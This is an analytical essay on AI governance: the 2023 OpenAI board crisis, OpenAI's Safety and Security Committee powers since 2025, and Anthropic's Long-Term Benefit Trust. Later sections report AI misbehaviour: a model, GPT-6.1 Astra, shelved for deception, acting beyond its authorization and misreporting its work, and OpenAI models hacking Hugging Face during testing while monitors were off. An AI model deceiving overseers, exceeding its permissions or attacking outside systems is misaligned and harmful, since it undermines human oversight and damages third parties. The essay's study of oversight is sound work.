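By Saturday, according to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite, the directors wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. That weekend the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied that the other directors were more supportive and that she had arranged the call. She and Sutskever agree that the call took place, and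 he said the talks were extremely brief.

On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision. Murati told Nadella that she would not sign the statement. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, and late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati texted Altman that things looked "very bad" for him, because the directors had explained to her all the reasons he couldn't be chief executive. Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Either the directors had wavered or Altman had misread the negotiations.

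On Monday, employees sent the directors a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of about 700, and Field puts the later total above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. He announced that he "deeply regrets" his part in the removal, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

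The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told employees that the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened and that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

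Altman and Microsoft had a say in who these directors were. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* describes text messages from that Tuesday in which Altman discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers "too risky", and Altman asked the group whether they could "live with it". Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. It could have, and the old directors did have to agree to the deal, but Altman was still helping to pick the people who would oversee him just after the board had dismissed him.

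### What the directors had not been told

McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. The former directors and executives gave several examples:

- ChatGPT. Altman allegedly kept the directors in the dark about the release of this and other products. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things".
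- The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and others. The directors thought Altman had not been open about his ownership of the fund. He controlled it until 2024, though Fan and Nguyen cite a report that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.
- GPT-4. The independent directors learned from an employee, and not from Altman, that Microsoft's test in India had skipped the Deployment Safety Board.
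- GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI released this later model in November 2023. Toner testified that it had not gone through the Deployment Safety Board and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need to, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*.

Murati's testimony makes the last example the most serious. Altman had told her that the company's lawyers thought the review unnecessary. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who then ran the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. She called this a "misalignment" between the two men.

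Sutskever was a much weaker witness on this point. He had put the story in his memo, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had heard the story from Murati and had never asked Kwon about it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest did not always reassure the directors either. Altman and Brockman disclosed their investments in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and did not vote when the board considered buying energy from it. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the proposal still seemed "super out of left field" to her.

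Altman refused to concede at the trial that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. Taylor, who joined the board only after the events in dispute, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). This was a victory for Altman, but the case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and the outcome did not depend on whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

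### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but not the report itself.

Some of the findings favored the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement had accurately given their reasons. Taylor also told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

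WilmerHale criticized the board for removing Altman hastily, without notifying important partners, making a full inquiry or letting him respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a fairly weak finding in his favor, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring it. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

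The summary doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust", which is equally consistent with Altman having lied and with the directors having wrongly believed he had. The two people who commissioned the review had joined the board under a deal Altman helped negotiate. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but without the full report, nobody outside OpenAI can check how thorough the lawyers were.

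### How far safety was a reason

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Murati testified that her own complaints about Altman were "completely management related". Asked why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

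This is good evidence against the most dramatic early theories that the directors had discovered a dangerous model and tried to stop it. None of the four appears to have testified to anything like that.

But safety also played a part. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026). Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. McCauley said the directors were losing confidence in their oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

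The directors seem to have acted mainly because they no longer believed what Altman told them. This mattered to them partly because they expected to rely on him later for information about much more dangerous models. That was a reasonable concern for a board with a safety mission, but very hard to explain to employees who saw nothing wrong with the current product.

### Why the directors gave way

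Money was one reason employees signed the letter. OpenAI was in the middle of a share sale that would let them sell some of their shares. One former employee who signed told the newsletter Obsolete that people "had millions of dollars on the line" and were asking each other how the dismissal would affect the sale (*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers had told the attorney general that there was "zero support" for calling the letter a cash grab.

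The lawyers may be right that money wasn't the only motive. The same former employee said that many colleagues didn't really trust Altman but thought they had to choose between signing and watching the company die. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to get even less attention. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the staff thought Altman was honest, though much better evidence that they thought OpenAI would collapse without him.

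Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. Its job offer removed most of the risk that employees usually take when they resign in protest. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it as computing rather than cash, had built supercomputers for it, and held a license to its technology. If the staff moved, Microsoft would have the people, the technology and the machines, and OpenAI's directors would be left in charge of very little. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or Musk or starting a rival company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

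Alphabet's directors would be better placed in this respect, because Alphabet runs its own data centers and its employees can sell their shares on the stock market. The directors would still have to deal with the founders' votes.

The directors also hurt themselves by giving the public no examples of what Altman had done. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about it, even after talking to them. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Murati could have contradicted this, because she knew the allegations and had supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate and didn't realize that her own support would have done so.

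The board was also badly prepared. The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever knew of no attempt to interview any of them. He hadn't spoken to them himself either, explaining that "it didn't occur to me". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that at the trial he also blamed bad legal advice. He had misjudged the employees he worked with every day, not expecting them to feel strongly either way about losing Altman.

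The board had only four directors left after Friday, so it could not easily withstand one of them changing sides. It had also relied heavily on two executives, Murati and Sutskever, for its evidence. When both signed the letter, the directors lost their main witnesses and one of their four votes. Sutskever testified that he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI and that backing Altman's return was "a Hail Mary". He had not changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

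The three independent directors still had a majority and could legally have refused to resign. According to Sutskever, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit's directors have no duty to preserve a company that works against the nonprofit's purpose. But destroying OpenAI would probably have moved its research to Microsoft, whose directors had no such mission.

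### Whether the board lacked allies or skill

Some have concluded from this that legal power is worthless without allies. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return to a "powerful investor-supplier" and "an irreplaceable labor force", neither of which formally controlled the board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper on such structures with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman still runs OpenAI, and the people who tried to remove him for the sake of safety have left.

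The directors still had some bargaining power because nobody could remove them, and they got much more than they would have if Altman could have voted them out. He accepted an investigation and stayed off the board for more than three months, and one of the directors who had fired him remained on it. Altman told the Microsoft executives that he disliked the terms but wanted to save the company.

The other lesson is that the board had enough power and used it badly. Nadella called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and WilmerHale and Sutskever largely agree with him on this point. Microsoft's early statements suggest that Nadella might have accepted a new chief executive if the directors had called him beforehand with good evidence and a strong candidate. He backed Murati on Friday, and even on Sunday he said he looked forward to working with Shear. But he may have been saying what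 customers and investors needed to hear.

Some of the steps the directors should have taken, such as interviewing a dozen executives or consulting Microsoft, were risky because they could have alerted Altman. Sutskever had kept the memo from him because he thought Altman would put a stop to the discussions. Secrecy made the dismissal possible, but it also left the board with nobody ready to defend it.

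Murati and Sutskever knew the allegations better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter. This is some evidence against the idea that a better explanation would have won over the staff. But they signed on Monday, when the company already seemed to be collapsing, so their signatures are weaker evidence of how their colleagues would have reacted to a full explanation on Friday.

Employees' messages from Friday and Saturday, before Microsoft's offer, would be more informative. If most of them were about the share sale, a better explanation from the board would probably have achieved little. If employees mainly complained that they didn't know why Altman was gone, the board's silence was the bigger problem. Microsoft's internal discussions could show whether it was set on getting Altman back from the start or only turned against the directors as the weekend got worse.

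On current evidence, both explanations are probably partly right. The board's mistakes allowed the opposition to form within a weekend, and its dependence on Microsoft and the staff then left it no time to recover. The best test would be a second case in which a board dismissed a popular chief executive at a company just as dependent on one investor, but had a successor ready and published its reasons. If that board also had to reverse its decision, that would suggest that preparation matters much less than the support of investors and staff.

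A dispute over delaying a single model would also be a useful test. Employees are less likely to resign over a delay of a few weeks than over the loss of their chief executive, so directors might need fewer allies to win. OpenAI's board had no experience of delaying a model in 2023, but the nonprofit now has a safety committee that can order it.

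## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee that can halt a release

In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman because they distrusted him, and the company nearly collapsed. Their successors can intervene without dismissing anyone, because the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release of a single model.

The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But when OpenAI cancelled a model in September 2026, managers probably made the decision. The failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened during testing, where the committee's powers are much less clear.

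### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI originally wanted a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to change the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a different one. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The California Attorney General's memorandum sets out that state's terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments for Delaware.

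As long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, only it can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive, so someone else may be able to remove a director. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement. Its approval is also required for any change to the PBC's mission or governance guidelines, any sale of the company, and the issue of most new shares that carry a vote on directors.

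OpenAI had to include a rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The rule gives directors a strong answer to investors who complain about a delay, but it doesn't necessarily make them cautious. A director could sincerely argue that OpenAI should release a model quickly because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead, or because the company needs the revenue to pay for safety research. Both are arguments about the mission, and it would be hard to prove that the director was really thinking about the share price.

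The SSC's power to stop a release predates the agreements. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

The agreements mostly added protection for this power. They confirm that the committee can act even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit must also tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, though the state does not get a veto over it. The California agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing, while Alphabet's obligations under its antitrust settlement could end after four years.

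The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must receive the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. This helps only if managers keep those directors informed, and former directors say Altman failed to keep the board informed in 2023.

### What counts as "safety and security"

The phrase "safety and security" determines when directors must ignore profit and which of the PBC's actions need the committee's approval. The California agreement does not define it. The closest it comes is a reference to safety practices in "model development and deployment", which seems broad enough to include training.

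Releasing a model that can break into computers is clearly a matter of safety and security. This is less clear for resuming a test after something has gone wrong, signing a military contract or cutting the budget for monitoring models. The agreement promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety actions, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Anyone who doesn't know that practice can't tell which of these decisions the committee could block.

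Three documents would answer most of these questions, but none was public in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed how OpenAI was keeping its promises.

| Unpublished document | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| The nonprofit board's written consent of September 15, 2024 | The powers the board gave the SSC |
| The contract between the nonprofit and the PBC on the SSC's approval right | Which actions by the company need the committee's approval |
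| The Support and Services Agreement | What staff, research and access to models the PBC must give the nonprofit |

OpenAI must show the second of these to California's attorney general, along with any important amendments. State officials can therefore check what the committee may approve or refuse, even though the public can't.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also held up models on many other occasions because it had questions or wanted more data before its final review. He testified that there had been no pushback.

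There is no comparable public evidence that directors at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta have ever held up a frontier model. The informal delays may be as important as the formal ones, because managers who expect the committee to ask for certain data have a reason to collect it early. Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that the committee routinely looks at major models before release.

The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two days to finish a test and two months to build new safeguards would both count as a delay. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. A case where the committee refused a release that managers badly wanted would be much better evidence of its authority.

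In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, a critic of the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this view, but it is limited because nobody has described a disagreement between the committee and the company.

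### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of its authorization and the other on reporting what it had done.

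These flaws were especially serious in this model because users would have had fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

It is not publicly clear who made the decision, but it was most likely management. Jain, who works for the company, described the model as falling short of the company's own bar. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, also leaves the first decision to managers, and the SSC oversees the result. The committee would need to use its power to halt a release only if managers wanted to go ahead, and in this case they apparently didn't.

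The committee may have been consulted, or managers may have expected it to refuse. Either would reflect well on it, but without evidence of this, the decision shouldn't count as a third delay by the SSC. The decision does show that OpenAI's managers sometimes hold back a model themselves. This one was probably easier to give up than most, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two other new models the week before.

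The case also shows why the committee's power needs to go beyond the company's thresholds, which mostly concern whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a major cyberattack. A model could have adequate safeguards against that and still mislead its users about what it has done. If managers had wanted to release such a model, the agreements would have let the SSC stop them.

### Before and after the Hugging Face incident

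OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had hacked Hugging Face during testing. Its staff had seen warning signs since May. In late June, employees investigating suspicious activity advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and in early July the company resumed testing after fixing part of the problem.

None of these was a release decision, so the SSC's clearest power, to halt a release, did not apply. Its approval right might have covered the decision to resume testing, depending on the terms of the contract, which is unpublished. Even then, the committee could have used that right only if someone had told it about the decision.

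Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it showed poor judgment. Otherwise, the problem was that the information did not reach it, and more legal power would not have helped. It seems more likely that the committee did not know, since OpenAI itself took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack. But staff had known about some of the earlier problems for much longer than a week.

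Afterwards, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. New monitoring required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

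These were expensive steps, and OpenAI took them while Anthropic, its closest competitor, was insisting that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI presented the pause as the company's own decision. Whether the SSC asked for it is unknown.

OpenAI restarted the paused training run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the incident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. If Kolter's description of the committee's work still holds, the committee reviewed Astra before the release. What it asked for, and whether managers had to change anything, would be better evidence of its authority than the two delays he mentioned in court.

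### Overlapping boards and part-time members

Critics have focused on the people who run this arrangement. In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. Kolter was the only one who did not. The nonprofit's greatest power is to replace the PBC's directors, but in a vote to replace the whole PBC board, nine of the ten directors would have been voting on their own seats.

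The SSC has the same problem to a lesser degree. When OpenAI described the committee in 2024, its members besides Kolter were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. All three were also on the PBC's board in 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee that September. Unless its membership has otherwise changed, three of its five members also help govern the company whose models they review.

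One argument for some overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know the business and hear about problems sooner. Another is that they must follow the mission-only rule in both roles when the subject is safety, so their two jobs should not conflict on those questions. OpenAI must also train them every year on their duties to each board, although one of the trainers is the PBC's own chief compliance officer.

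Not For Private Gain also reports that six of the ten directors did business with OpenAI or had other interests in its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run a bank and a financial company that are OpenAI customers. Those ties don't make either of them hostile to safety, and a customer might want OpenAI to be careful. But the PBC's board itself decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

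The members of the SSC also work part-time, and as of September there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the PBC. It had hired people for its charitable grants but had not appointed a chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This is an odd way to describe an organization whose committee can overrule the company on safety, but he was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read too much into it.

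The nonprofit could fix the staffing problem itself. Under the California agreement, the PBC must give the nonprofit the people, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee lacks analysts, it is most likely because the nonprofit's board hasn't insisted on them. Most of that board's members also sit on the board of the PBC, which would have to pay for the analysts.

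A small committee with no staff of its own depends heavily on employees willing to speak up. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts.

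The letter gives only the dismissed employees' side of the dispute. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the SSC will hear less about problems, even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them. The California agreement gives the SSC no explicit say over the dismissal of safety staff, whereas Meta can't remove the people who run its privacy program without a board committee's consent.

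### The outdated framework

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and promised to review it at least once a year. In September 2026 the framework still did not mention that the SSC belonged to the nonprofit or could stop a release. More seriously, it contained no safeguards for the Critical level when Astra reached it, although OpenAI had intended to specify them before any model did. Staff therefore had to work out the precautions while already dealing with the model.

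A framework gives directors something to check a decision against. If managers invent the safeguards for a model as they go, the SSC has no agreed standard for judging whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI conceded part of the criticism in August, when it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but it disputes other parts. In May it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers this framework narrower and weaker, partly because it applies mainly to models released outside the company, and doubts OpenAI's commitment to the practices the new framework leaves out. But when OpenAI (2026) released the new framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. The company also denies a *Financial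 Times* report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### New members and outside assessors

Christiano's appointment is probably OpenAI's best answer to its critics. He led alignment research at the company until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He seems unlikely to approve models without reading the test results.

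Christiano is only one member of the committee. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI in that job. In his statement, he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC by that standard, because the evidence for its two delays is a short passage of testimony.

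In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside experts work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. On this point OpenAI did what the dismissed researchers had asked, which was not to use their case as an excuse to end such work. METR was the partner they were most worried about.

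These assessors could partly make up for the SSC's lack of staff, especially if they met its members without managers present, as Meta's privacy assessor does with Meta's directors. The SSC will benefit much less if the assessors report mainly to the managers whose work they assess.

OpenAI also now monitors its models in most uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This addresses a failure in July, when the company's monitors were not running on the evaluations in question. The change improves how managers supervise models, and it might also give directors better information, but only if someone tells them what the monitors find.

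### What was due by October 2026

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Christiano, who is only an observer on the PBC's board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

This clearly satisfies Delaware, which asked for at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to those who were directors in October 2025, one of them should have left the PBC's board, and Christiano doesn't count. That reading seems too strict to me, because the purpose was surely to have a second person without a seat at the company, and a new director serves that purpose at least as well. But removing an existing director from the PBC's board would also have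 reduced the overlap between the boards by one.

The PBC must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published a report by September 2026. The agreement sets no exact date, but a report published after the first anniversary of the restructuring, in late October, would be late.

Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", what resources the SSC has, and when the committee has used its powers. The agreement requires none of this, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a report that describes scientific discoveries and charitable grants without mentioning the committee.

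### What a share listing would change

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. This would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because its rights come from the Class N shares and not from the size of its stake. New shareholders could not appoint directors unless the nonprofit agreed in writing, and it would have to notify California at least 21 days before consenting.

The nonprofit's board can also choose to give up the Class N shares, and the agreement would then no longer guarantee the nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors. The board has shown no sign so far of wanting to do this. A more immediate question is whether the SSC's approval right would survive a listing unchanged, because it depends on the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC.

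The pressure on directors would probably grow. Investors and employees who own shares would see within minutes how far a delayed model had lowered the share price. The mission-only rule would protect directors who accepted that loss, though their decision would still be unpopular. But employees could sell their shares on any trading day, so a board decision would no longer threaten one particular share sale, as it did in 2023.

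A listing could also make the SSC easier to understand. A company that sells shares to the American public generally has to file its certificate of incorporation and its most important contracts, and describe who controls it. Anthropic's filing revealed much about its trust. OpenAI might have to publish the contract that defines the committee's approval right, or at least tell investors which decisions the committee can block.

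## Anthropic's trust: outsiders who choose most of the board

Outsiders elect four of Anthropic's seven directors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a single model.

Judging by Anthropic's filings, the trust can't stop a model itself. It can only ask its directors to do so, and replace them if they refuse. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, so the directors it had chosen weren't a majority of those serving.

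### How the trust works

The trust got its powers in 2023, when Anthropic closed a large private funding round and amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. According to Anthropic, this stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The stock carries no right to profits, so the trust doesn't gain financially if a new model sells well, and the trustees own no Anthropic shares.

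Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage to achieve a goal. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as the children of whoever set them up. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design Anthropic's trust, described it with his co-authors in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

The trust has five seats, and its trustees choose new members by majority vote. According to Zinner, trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, and they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on that committee, so management learns of a new trustee in advance.

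The trust started with one of five board seats and was due to get a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, more than a year before the deadline.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director, partly by elimination:

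| Elected by | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one vacancy |
| Shareholders | 3 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, his sister; Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital |

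### Whether the trust can block a decision

Press accounts differ on how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Two months earlier, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) described electing most of the board as the trust's one major formal power.

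Anthropic's registration statement, published four days after the *Journal* story, supports Weinberg and Pau. Its cover states that Class T stock has no other voting rights on matters put to shareholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A decision to release a model surely falls under either management or strategy.

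The disagreement may come from the trust's right to advance notice. Anthropic has to tell the trust before certain important steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. As loops reads the charter, the notice presumably gives the trust time to persuade its directors to vote against the step. In that case the directors, rather than the trust, would block it. Neither example covers an ordinary release, in which Anthropic keeps the model and sells access to it.

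Under the charter in force before the listing, the only thing the trust could block by itself was the conversion of its Class T stock into ordinary shares, which was one way it could lose its powers. It had no veto over Anthropic's models.

If Anthropic were about to release a model the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees would have to convince the directors they had elected to oppose it. Those directors owe their duties to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. They would then have to win a board vote, which they could do by four to three if every seat were filled. If one of their seats were empty, the vote might be tied at three to three. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so he could have released the model over the objections of every director the trust had elected.

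The trustees could replace any of the trust's directors who disagreed with them. But they would have to find new directors who shared their view, and by the time those directors had studied the evidence, customers might already be using the model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act much faster because it can order a halt directly, but the trust's power is broader. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, and a board majority can dismiss the chief executive, refuse to pay for a training run or rewrite the safety framework. An executive who expects to lose a board vote also has good reason to avoid it, so the trust may well influence decisions without the public being able to tell.

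### The trust's place in the safety framework

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust has received information but has had no vote. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a manager called the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy and had to consult the trust about them.

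The trust may have gained a stronger right since then. A 2026 blog post by thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, mentions that the trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. If that is correct, the trustees don't have to rely entirely on what managers tell them, but they would still need the directors to act on the reviewers' findings.

The trustees can probably best influence a particular model through the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products are safe before selling them, which is more relevant experience than most directors have.

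### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic became a public company on November 19, 2026. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so one vote per share would have left him and his co-founders with little say over the general vote. Instead, the company gave them a special share. It now has five classes of stock:

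| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | One share that elects four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
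| N | Mostly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decides most other shareholder questions. The founders win all of these votes if they agree. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic can't dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock. The founders will also keep control if they give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, as each has pledged to do. Class F disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

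After that, Class A holders would control the general vote. Anthropic's board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder. The trust would keep its stock, which has no expiry date. At that point the trust would probably choose most of the people who run Anthropic, though Mowshowitz expects it to run the company itself.

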